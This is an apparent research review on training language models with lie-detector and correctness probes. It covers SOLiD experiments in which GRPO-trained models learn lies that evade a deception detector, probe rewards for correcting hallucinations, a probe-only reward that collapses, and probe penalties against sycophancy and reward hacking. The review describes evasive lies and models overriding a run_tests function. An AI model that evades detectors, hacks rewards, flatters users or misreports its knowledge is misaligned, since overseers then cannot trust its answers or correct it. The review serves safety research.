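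The reward model must have learned to partly distinguish flagged from unflagged lies, because GRPO received information about the detector only through the reward model. A reward model that couldn't distinguish them would have given both kinds roughly the average score for a lie. That average was below the score for the truth at every cutoff in the table, so training would have favored honesty.

### Detector accuracy

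A higher true positive rate leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the numerical rewards instead of the preference labels. It identified nearly all truthful answers. It also identified about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%.

Over the same range, the trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a moderate loss of accuracy alone could cause so large a change. The change may be this large because GRPO amplifies small differences in score. Training keeps making undetected lies more common if they score slightly higher than honest answers, and less common if they score slightly lower.

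The second reward model also made deception harder to prevent. The policy became honest only when the detector's true positive rate reached about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model by the same appendix's estimate. A developer with a better reward model may therefore need a better detector. This is a concern for larger systems, which can learn the same pattern from fewer examples.

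The true positive rate is a useful measure of the detector here because a truthful answer earns 1 whether or not it is flagged, so false alarms waste the expert's time but don't distort the labels. In other settings it would be a poor measure on its own, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Loosening the cutoff therefore increases honesty but takes more expert time, especially at high true positive rates, where catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

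### Exploration

GRPO and DPO started from the same preference data, but only GRPO samples new answers. If the reward model scores a vague lie above a blunt one, the GRPO update favors the vague lie, and later samples contain more like it. DPO trains on one fixed lie per prompt, so the model can learn that labelers sometimes prefer lies but has much less opportunity to learn which features of a lie lead them to prefer it.

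Cundy and Gleave support this explanation by comparing the DPO models with a model that lies as often as the labels prefer lies. By their formula, that rate would rise linearly from 12% with a perfect detector to 73% with a useless one, though they start the line at 5% because of the same error. DPO's deception rate was much closer to this line than GRPO's, as one would expect if DPO had learned how often labelers prefer lies but not how to avoid the detector.

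However, the comparison between DPO and GRPO does not isolate the effect of exploration, because DPO also lacks a separate reward model and the version used here has additional terms in its loss. Running DPO repeatedly on new answers from the current model would be a cleaner test. Cundy and Gleave also note that DPO usually performs somewhat worse than GRPO in ordinary post-training. The honesty of the DPO-trained models might partly reflect weaker optimization, in which case a developer who chose DPO for safety would give up some of the improvement from training.

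### The KL penalty

The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. As β increased, deception fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave think the model stayed honest in this case because the reward model failed to recognize the few undetected lies.

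This fits the earlier calculation for the best possible policy, in which an undetectable lie scoring one point more than the truth was rare at β = 0.5 but more likely than the honest answer at β = 0.1. The reward model was imperfect and training stopped before the optimum, so the calculation shows only how quickly the restraint weakens as β falls.

Very weak penalties also damaged the writing. At β = 0.001, every answer began with a note about responding with caution, followed by a vague reference to "initial reports". At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from strange wording. By contrast, with DPO and a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the deception rate stayed below 10% at every β that Cundy and Gleave tried.

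### What the evading answers looked like

In one test example, an assistant runs a virtual museum and has invented an exhibit about a company's progress towards net-zero emissions. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. The dataset's truthful answer says the exhibit is not based on independently verified data, and the detector scores it at about 0.00000002. The deceptive answer, which claims that third-party audits have confirmed the achievements, scores above 0.9999.

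A model trained with GRPO and a strict cutoff gave evasive answers instead. One said that the exhibit drew on public reports, that the net-zero goal was part of the company's "verified corporate strategies", and that no independent verification was required. That answer scored 0.00064, while a more direct lie, that the exhibit used verified data, scored 0.119. Cundy and Gleave also lowered the score by hand, to 0.07, by writing a false answer full of words common in the dataset's truthful answers, such as "unfortunately". But the detector wasn't simply matching words, because it scored the same lie above 0.999 in Russian and in verse.

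Many of the lies that evaded the detector could still be distinguished from honest answers. In the model that lied 93% of the time, most answers scored below the training cutoff but well above typical truthful answers. A developer could catch many of them by lowering the cutoff and accepting more false alarms. This would work less well for the DPO model, whose scores were also elevated even though 85% of its answers were truthful. The lower cutoff is useful for checking a finished model, but if the developer used it to label new training data, the model could learn to score below it too.

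### Larger models and a stricter judge

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

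High true positive rates again led to mostly honest models, and low rates led to more deception. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This trend was statistically robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the 405-billion-parameter model had only one run.

Part of this improvement came from the models rather than the oversight. Before this training, the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their answers and the largest in less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected lies depended about equally on the reference model's rate and on how strongly the reward model favored such lies. With detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. The larger models still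 ended up more honest because they had started out more honest.

The transition between honesty and deception was less steep than in the original experiment. At a true positive rate of about 70%, the 8-billion-parameter model deceived in 57.5% of its answers when judged with Cundy and Gleave's instructions, while Cundy and Gleave had reported over 85%. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the main causes are their control of the KL divergence and a reward model trained for half as long.

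They also wrote stricter instructions for the judge that count misleading omissions as deceptive, which raised the figure for the same model to 74%. In one example, a curator asks whether a museum's collection is ready for a gala, and the assistant replies that all is going smoothly without mentioning that a prized vase is probably counterfeit. Under the original instructions, the judge called this truthful. When the two sets of instructions disagreed about the trained model's answers, a human reviewer who didn't know either verdict sided with the stricter one in 28 of 33 cases. Cundy and Gleave's low deception rates, such as the 8% in the table, may therefore be underestimates, because training had taught models the kind of lie their judge tended to miss.

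Cundy and Gleave reported detector scores from the original model's activations rather than the trained policy's, which raised another doubt about their results. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained policy's activations and ran it on them. The share of undetected lies changed by no more than the variation between runs, so at least with this type of probe and cutoff, reading the policy's activations revealed no more of its lies than reading the original model's. They ran this test only after training, so it doesn't show what would happen if the labels came from a detector that read the policy's activations during training.

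### Removing the expert

Cundy and Gleave also tried SOLiD-Defer, a version that gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking an expert. In the example with 120,000 answers, this avoids all 48,600 expert checks. But the detector's false alarms now affect the labels. If it flags both answers in a pair, the preferred one is chosen at random, and if it flags only the truthful one, the undetected lie is very likely to be preferred.

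The models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies, but one run at 95% was much more deceptive. Cundy and Gleave suggested that false alarms might have given the reward model more information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this effect, even in a test where the detector flagged about half of truthful answers. SOLiD-Defer produced about as many undetected lies as the full procedure, roughly 10 to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This result is better supported than the single bad run but hard to explain. They offer one possible explanation, that the most clearly honest answers still received the highest rewards among the honest ones.

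### Detectors on unfamiliar lies

Cundy and Gleave fitted their detector to the same dataset they used it on. Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted detectors to other data and used them to label DolusChat. At a true positive rate of 90%, a detector fitted to DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors fitted to the MASK benchmark flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. The trained models were about as honest as before, but with Qwen the expert would have to check around half of the truthful answers.

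These comparisons assume that the developer knows the detector's true positive rate on the new data. Measuring that rate requires labeled lies from the new task, and a developer who borrows a detector from another dataset may not have them. A cutoff that catches 90% of lies in one dataset could catch far fewer in another.

A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text by other models and then labeled answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the detector on Llama's own answers largely solved this, so Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to train the detector on text from the same model whose answers it will label.

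A more serious weakness was that the detector missed most of the lies the model told without being instructed to. The researchers usually got deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive, and the detector separated these from truthful answers to the same question almost perfectly. But the model sometimes lied without the instruction, and the detector flagged only 9% of those lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. By the break-even calculation, a lie that the detector catches 9% of the time earns 1.73 points on average, well above the 1 point for telling the truth.

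Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The uninstructed lies were subtle, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one pair, both answers disclose that explosives had passed through a shipping company's checks, so the "deceptive" one may not deserve its label. Still, developers most need to catch uninstructed lies, and a true positive rate measured mainly on instructed lies could be a poor guide to how many uninstructed ones the detector would catch.

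### How closely this resembles real training

Every DolusChat conversation contains the fact that exposes the lie. A language model that reads the conversation can therefore find the lie without looking at activations, as GPT-4o did when it judged the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such text-based monitors to do better than probes on this dataset. The experiments test how a model responds to an imperfect detector, but not whether activations can reveal lies that the text does not.

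The simulated labelers also have a simpler task than real ones, because every comparison is between a truthful answer and a lie, and all truthful answers are equally good. Real labelers mostly compare answers that differ in helpfulness, clarity and correctness, and these differences would compete with the detector's effect on the labels. Cundy and Gleave expect the same three factors to matter on other datasets, but with a different threshold.

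They also doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use a strong KL penalty, because reasoning models are trained with ever smaller values of β. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly answer this. Their models ended training at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the reference model, while Olmo 3, an open model, stayed closer to its reference model, with a reported divergence of only 0.075 at the end of its final run. More aggressive training runs may move much further from theirs. Preference training is also becoming a smaller part of post-training, as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Neither group tested SOLiD in that kind of training or on models that reason at length before answering.

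## Rewarding factual claims with probes

The lie-detector experiments based a model's reward on whether its answer was a lie. Other experiments reward a model when a probe indicates that what it wrote is correct. Correctness is easier to label than honesty, because a grader can look up a fact without knowing what the model believes. But a probe trained on these labels may measure accuracy instead of honesty.

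### An early attempt with yes-or-no questions

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, built a reward for "truthfulness", which it defines narrowly as answering yes-or-no questions correctly. The questions came from QNLI, a dataset for judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The policy was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the probe read the activations of a different model, the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA.

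To score an answer, Macijauskas put the question and answer into a prompt that asked whether the text was truthful. One copy of the prompt ended in "yes" and another in "no". UnifiedQA processed both copies, and the reward was

r = σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the last token of each copy and w holds the probe's weights. Vicuna then learned from these rewards through PPO.

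The original plan was to find w without labels, using CCS or a faster related method called VINC. But on QNLI, the VINC probe had an AUROC of only 0.536, while logistic regression with 10,000 labeled examples reached 0.940. All the successful runs used the logistic regression probe.

The probe had not been trained on answers other than "Yes" and "No" and gave some of them very high scores, so Vicuna began to produce more of them. A fixed reward of −1 for these answers made training much more stable. Every run still failed eventually when the trained weights became invalid numbers, and the results come from copies of the model that Macijauskas had saved after one or two hours.

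In those copies, accuracy on QNLI rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version of Vicuna and from 69.0% to 87.0% for another. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by about 1.5 percentage points. These results show that reinforcement learning can work with a probe's score as the reward, but they are weak evidence that such a reward can draw out hidden knowledge. The probe needed QNLI labels, which could have served as the reward directly, and the thesis does not compare the two. The reward also carried no information about Vicuna's beliefs, because it came from another model's activations. And since the policy could only answer "Yes" or "No", the experiment could not test whether it would learn to reword wrong answers until the probe accepted them.

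### Collecting labels for long answers

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied probe-based rewards to much freer text. They trained Google's chat model Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims, which they call hallucinations.

They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer and looked them up on the web. It checked every claim twice, and a verdict counted only if both checks agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini rated 65.5% as supported and 22.9% as unsupported. The rest were unclear.

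Next, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim. The prompt presented the answer as a student's work in which a grader had flagged a possible error. Gemma maintained 39.5% of the claims, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini, again with web search, graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, whereas 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

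These labels supplied the training data for four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The *localization probe* marks which tokens belong to the same claim.
- The *classification probe* estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The *correction probe* estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error.
- The *retraction probe* estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim.

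The probes are more complex than the linear ones used in most honesty research. The localization probe is a small four-layer neural network, and the other three learn which tokens to weight most heavily when computing a score. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data.

### One claim through the pipeline

In one test answer, the trained model cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The book does not exist. Valiant published his relevant work from that period in research papers.

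The localization probe marks the citation as a claim, and the classification probe scores it. A score of at least 0.7 flags the claim, and the model then responds to it in a separate conversation. During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and an algorithm similar to GRPO compares their rewards.

Prasad and colleagues summarize the reward as the product of legibility, substance and probe score, but their detailed rules are as follows:

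- An illegible or badly formatted response gets −0.2.
- A vague response gets 0, as does one that mentions the grader or does something other than what it announced.
- Any other correction gets the correction probe's probability, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. If the replacement is not specific enough, the reward can't exceed 0.65.
- Any other retraction gets 0.65 × (p − μ), where p is the retraction probe's probability and the software limits p − μ to the same range.

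The number μ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the responses and falls when they make up less. Without an adjustment like this, the model might learn to retract everything, since retracting is easier than correcting.

As an example with invented scores, suppose the model writes four responses to the flagged citation. A specific correction gets a reward of 0.8 from its probe. A retraction has p = 0.9, and μ is 0.1, so its reward is 0.65 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.52. A vague denial gets 0 and a garbled response gets −0.2. The average reward is 0.28, so the advantages before scaling are +0.52, +0.24, −0.28 and −0.48, in the same order. Training therefore makes the correction and the retraction more likely.

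At test time, the system can also sample 32 responses. It selects the most common action among them, then uses the response of that type that the matching probe scores highest. The system inserts this response directly after the claim, and the model continues writing. For the Valiant citation, the chosen response was that there was no such book and that Valiant's contributions had appeared in papers. Gemini graded this as a successful fix.

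### What the 58% reduction consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The table shows the breakdown, averaged over three training runs.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | 100% |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 90% |
| Trained model with responses inserted, before crediting any fixes | 9.6 | 55% |
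| The same, after crediting fixes and subtracting harm to true claims | 7.4 | 42% |

The trained model accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction by itself. This is a side effect, because the reward scored only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers.

Inserting the responses accounts for 35 points. Once a correction is in the text, later sentences are less likely to build on the error, and the model may also become more careful in general. The model also makes fewer claims, 59.1 per answer compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma. But at the original error rate, that would remove only about one false claim per answer, whereas insertion removed about six.

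The remaining 13 points come from the responses resolving errors. In an average answer, the classification probe catches 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims, and the responses resolve 3.1 of those. They also wrongly correct or retract 0.9 true claims, which the calculation subtracts.

The 58% reduction therefore comes from the whole system, and much of it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. When the original Gemma used the same detectors and inserted its own responses, false claims fell by 31%. They also fell by 31% with the trained model when the system sampled one response per flagged claim and stored it separately instead of inserting it. Inserting that single response increased the reduction to about 57%, so sampling 32 responses added little.

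With one response per flagged claim, reinforcement learning raised the share of detected errors that Gemma fixed from about 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted from 13% to 36%. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the data for the two reward probes, which in a single run gave a reduction of 39.4% with insertion and 9.6% without. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and the model came to hallucinate more.

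### True claims that the model gave up

When the classification probe wrongly flagged a true claim, Gemma maintained the claim 29–44% of the time before training and almost never afterward. The headline figure only partly reflects this drawback.

The design of the reward probably explains this. Both reward probes were trained only on responses to false claims, so they had no examples of a model giving up a true one. The retraction probe can reward a clear, specific retraction even if the original claim was right. A response announced as a correction or retraction gets no reward if it maintains the claim instead. A model trained this way can learn to treat every flagged claim as wrong.

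The damage is limited because the classification probe is usually right. When the system inserted responses at the 0.7 cutoff, about 85% of the claims the probe flagged were false. A less precise probe would have led the model to disown many more true claims. Developers could include wrongly flagged claims in the reward probes' training data and reward the model for maintaining those claims.

### Costs and side effects

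Prasad and colleagues estimated a roughly ninetyfold saving, but their estimate leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the estimate's price of $35 per 1,000 searches, those roughly 1.65 million requests would cost about $58,000. With that cost included, a single training run would be between five and six times cheaper than one that used Gemini for every reward. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

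The tests for side effects were mostly reassuring. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within one point of the original, except on the general knowledge test MMLU, where it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. It made 63.4 claims per answer when the system inserted nothing, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. In side-by-side comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Gemini was instructed to consider accuracy, so one might have expected a model with 10% fewer false claims to do better.

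Inserted responses caused a different problem in about 3% of answers. A mistaken retraction near the beginning sometimes led the model to keep making claims and withdrawing them for the rest of the answer.

Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so the evaluation would miss any error that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk. Some of the improvement may still come from the model learning what Gemini accepts.

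### Why the probes still worked after training

The reward probes ran on the original Gemma's activations during training, so the policy could have gamed them only through its wording. Such gaming can't have been the main effect, because Gemini's grades improved along with the rewards.

Prasad and colleagues found that, at test time, the same probes worked almost as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. When they used the probes to choose among 32 responses, the chosen response resolved 55.3% of the correctly flagged errors with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the original model's. When the system inserted nothing, the classification probe caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% before training.

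The two models started from the same weights and stayed close, which probably explains why the probes transferred. The learning rate was low, and a KL penalty limited changes in the answers. In a blog post about the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behavior was far easier than changing representations. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because a change in the policy's representations could not increase the reward. It doesn't show whether the probes would have stayed accurate if the reward had come from the policy's own activations.

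### Accuracy and honesty

Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as the model's degree of belief. If Gemma internally represented the Valiant book as doubtful but cited it without qualification, a retraction brings its words closer to its beliefs, and the training made it more honest. But the probes' labels came from web searches, so the probes may have learned signs that a claim is likely to be false, such as an obscure subject or a very specific date, without Gemma representing any doubt about it.

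Some of the results suggest that Gemma's activations contained information that its written ratings did not convey. When the probes chose among 256 responses from the original model, the chosen response resolved the error 34% of the time, compared with 22% when the choice was based on Gemma's written ratings of the same responses and 17% for a single response. The comparison with written ratings favors the probes, however, because they had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded examples.

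The rise in successful corrections supports the same conclusion. The reward scored the model's output but did not supply the right answer, so the model must have used information it already had. However, Gemini sometimes counted a correction as successful when the correction replaced an invented detail with a safe general statement. In one case, the model had illustrated a medical condition with a fabricated road accident, and the correction listed common causes instead.

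In a blog post, Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use such knowledge. It may be unsure whether the task calls for facts or fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confident answers that nobody checked. The computation that detects an error might also have little influence on the computation that writes the claim.

A reward for accuracy can also encourage statements that are not honest. Many of the corrections begin with "actually, let me check that", although the model had no search tool and checked nothing. Many retractions describe the model as "not familiar with" something, but the grader assessed whether the retraction withdrew the false claim, not whether the model lacked the knowledge.

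When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected itself, accurately explaining that the government had seized the company's records. Later in the same answer, it said it was not familiar with any case of that name. In another answer, it withdrew false details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known tax case, but also suggested that the case did not exist. If the model knew about these cases, it misreported its own knowledge in these retractions.

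The questions also gave the model no reason to lie. A test of honesty would have to compare what the model says under pressure to lie with what it believes, as the MASK benchmark does. The results are good evidence that probes can reward factual accuracy in long answers, but they do not show whether the same method would discourage deliberate deception.

### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

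A smaller experiment had a much worse outcome. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford, tested a probe for correct answers in an arithmetic game called Countdown. The player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 97, 11 and 46 can make 62 as 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check every answer exactly, so the students could see when the probe's scores no longer matched the correctness of the answers.

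They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using rewards from the exact checker. A linear probe at the end of the trained model's written reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether its answer would be correct. The table shows the effect of using this probe in different ways. The test sets differ somewhat, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Use of the probe | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
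|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 answers from a finished model | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Sole reward, starting from the model trained with the checker | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Sole reward, starting from the model before that training | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Probe score multiplied by the checker's score as the reward | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing which 4 of 8 answers to use in training, with the checker's reward | 58.3% | 59.8% |

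The probe improved accuracy by 12 points when used as a selector. Training with the probe as the only reward lowered accuracy in both runs while the probe's score rose to 0.99, so a developer without a checker would have seen only the rising score. In the run that started from the better model, the probe and the checker gave similar scores for about 30 steps before they diverged.

Yeung and Ramaswamy trace at least part of the failure to writing style. They counted stock features of methodical reasoning, such as numbered steps and the phrase "let me". In the model trained with the checker, answers with more of these features were more often correct, and the probe apparently learned the association. By the end of the run that started from the weaker model, every answer had at least three of the features, compared with 15% of answers from the checker-trained model. The features no longer predicted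 correctness. For example, when asked to reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model presented its reasoning as a step-by-step analysis but used 97 twice.

The students describe the problem as giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe, but the probe's score entered training only as a number in the reward. The probe read a copy of the model that the software updated to the latest version each round, so the setup was between a frozen-copy detector and a live one. A fully frozen copy would probably have had the same weakness, since the model could exploit the probe through its wording alone.

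They also report that pushing activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy after this training but not before. The evidence for this is weak. The effect was 8 points relative to pushing along a random direction, measured on about 100 examples, which is roughly 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The effect also reversed when they pushed harder.

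Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. Using the probe to choose training examples was also safe in this experiment. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the students counted only one answer per problem. Both methods also need an exact checker, which is missing where a probe would be most useful as a reward.

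It is unclear why the probe reward worked for Gemma and failed for Qwen. Gemma was 24 times larger, and its reward probes were trained on many failed corrections written in much the same style as successful ones. Its reward also included separate checks on the text. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.02 for Gemma and 0.001 for Qwen, and the Qwen runs used a learning rate ten times higher. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the students ran the probe-only reward only twice, on a very small model.

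## Probe penalties for sycophancy and reward hacking

Researchers have also used probe penalties against sycophancy and reward hacking, two faults that are close to dishonesty and often easier to label. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user against the evidence, as when an AI medical assistant agrees with a patient who suggests that smoking strengthens the gums. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model that writes programs might replace the function that tests them with one that checks nothing, and so get full marks for a program that doesn't work.

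Sycophancy and reward hacking are not always dishonest. An assistant that says smoking strengthens the gums is mistaken but honest if it believes the claim. Writing a program that skips its tests is not a verbal claim, but a comment saying the program passed them would be false.

### A sycophancy probe in the reward model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) put their probe in RLHF's reward model instead of the policy. They trained it on 398 labeled examples, including opinion questions, movie reviews and comments on poems. A probe trained only on the opinion questions treated all agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions about movie reviews and labeled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. At layer 16, the probe classified 94% of its test examples correctly.

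The new reward is R − λS, where R is the original reward and S is the probe's score. Papadatos and Freedman left out the logistic function, so S is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others, which therefore earn a bonus. They chose λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, λS varied about 75% as much as R. In an invented example with λ = 0.25, a flattering comment on a poem has R = 2.0 and S = 3, and a candid one has R = 1.6 and S = −1. The flattering comment's reward falls to 1.25 and the candid one's rises to 1.85.

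They tested this reward with best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The chat model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the software kept the one with the highest reward. The model commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user praised the poem, and once after the user criticized it. GPT-4 then judged whether each opinion had made the comment more positive. They measured sycophancy by subtracting how often criticism made the comment more positive from how often praise did. For comparison, the related model Starling-LM became more positive 70% of the time after praise and 7% after criticism, a gap of 63 points.

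With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, the gap grew as the number of answers increased without the penalty, but shrank with it. The result was less clear with Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, because selection reduced the gap even without the penalty. Adding the penalty still reduced it further.

This was a mild test because choosing among 32 answers from an unchanged model leaves little chance of finding wording that fools a probe. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments remained useful. The probe also read a different model from the one that wrote the answers, as in Macijauskas's experiment.

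### Sycophancy during training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives nearly the same penalty from theory. It looks for the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing a model's agreement with false claims, and arrives at a fixed penalty on such agreement. It cites Papadatos and Freedman's experiment as validation, but this overstates the experiment's support because it trained only a probe. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement.

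Wong and colleagues tested penalties during reinforcement learning in the medical setting described above. Half of the patients suggested a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Ordinary training still made the model more sycophantic, even though correct answers earned a higher reward.

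Penalizing answers with a sycophancy probe trained on other data did not help. The researchers then used easier questions, lowered the probe's cutoff and dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them. These changes reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the patients' suggestions, and reduced medical performance by 1.2 points. Using a language model to judge only the text worked at least as well. With easier questions, a lower cutoff and a more capable judge, this approach reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing medical performance.

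A model can also become sycophantic when hardly any of its training answers look sycophantic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OLMo 3, an open model that gives in to users more often after DPO. A judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the preference pairs, and more often in the rejected answer than in the preferred one. The suspected cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small, much less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answers. DPO may pass that difference on to the trained model even if no single pair shows it.

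Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. Penalizing individual answers was no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall. The successful method penalized how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction in its activations. This kept sycophancy at its earlier level while preserving the benefits of DPO, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe still separated the cases perfectly.

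### Penalizing or dropping programs that cheat

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post that preceded the larger study by Wong and colleagues, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared penalizing flagged answers with dropping them from training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate each program, and a program could replace that function by defining its own version. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers to test problems were incorrect and replaced run_tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced it anyway.

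The researchers tried four kinds of monitor: exact labels (the ground truth), those labels with some flipped at random, a linear probe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of the text. When a monitor flagged an answer, they either subtracted 3 points, which canceled the reward for a correct program, or dropped the answer. They ran each combination three times.

- *Exact labels.* Cheating fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping. Both methods produced better programmers than training without the loophole did.
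- *Labels with 90% accuracy.* With the penalty, one run learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. At reduced accuracy, dropping prevented less cheating than the penalty but did less harm to programming.
- *Probe.* No run learned to cheat with the penalty, and the final cheating rate was 0%. One run did with dropping.
- *Language-model judge.* The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs with dropping learned to cheat. Both methods left the model a much worse programmer than the probe or exact labels did.

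Dropping did not eliminate cheating even with exact labels, because correct programs that also replaced the tests kept their reward. Replacing tests therefore became more common, and some of the programs that did it were incorrect.

The penalty with 90% accurate labels failed for a different reason. It made cheating less rewarding than the average honest attempt, but cheating still earned 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for a typical failed attempt. Cheating was therefore the better choice on problems the model couldn't solve. By the post's calculation, a penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

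In the larger study, Wong and colleagues found that all unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its models retreated from cheating and then returned to it, and the return depended strongly on how rarely they could earn the reward legitimately. The paper proposes computing a score for a "shortcut" direction in the activations and subtracting it from GRPO's advantage instead of from the reward.

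### Whether the probe kept working

The probe in *Steering RL Training* had an AUROC of 0.99 before training, but it classified only 80% of the answers correctly during the penalty runs. It still prevented cheating better than the randomly weakened monitor, which was right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. Chance could also explain the difference, since each method had only three runs and most runs had either almost no cheating or a lot of it.

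In runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. The model may have learned to evade them, but accuracy could also have fallen because cheating became more common. A monitor that passes 90% of honest programs and catches 60% of cheating ones is 90% accurate when all the programs are honest and 60% accurate when all of them cheat. Reporting true and false positive rates separately would avoid this ambiguity.

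The researchers fitted the probe to the original model's activations, but the post doesn't make clear which model's activations it read during training. The later study used a live detector, ran each experiment ten times and trained for twice as many steps. Its results were much worse. With a penalty based on a general deception probe, the model learned to cheat in most runs, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained model.

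The two results are compatible, because the successful probe had learned from examples of cheating in the same task. When Wong and colleagues trained a live probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, it also suppressed cheating. The model's activations still drifted towards lower scores in seven runs with the problems in a new order. A probe may therefore work well as a penalty when developers already have examples of the fault, but then they could often also write a check that looks for it in the text.

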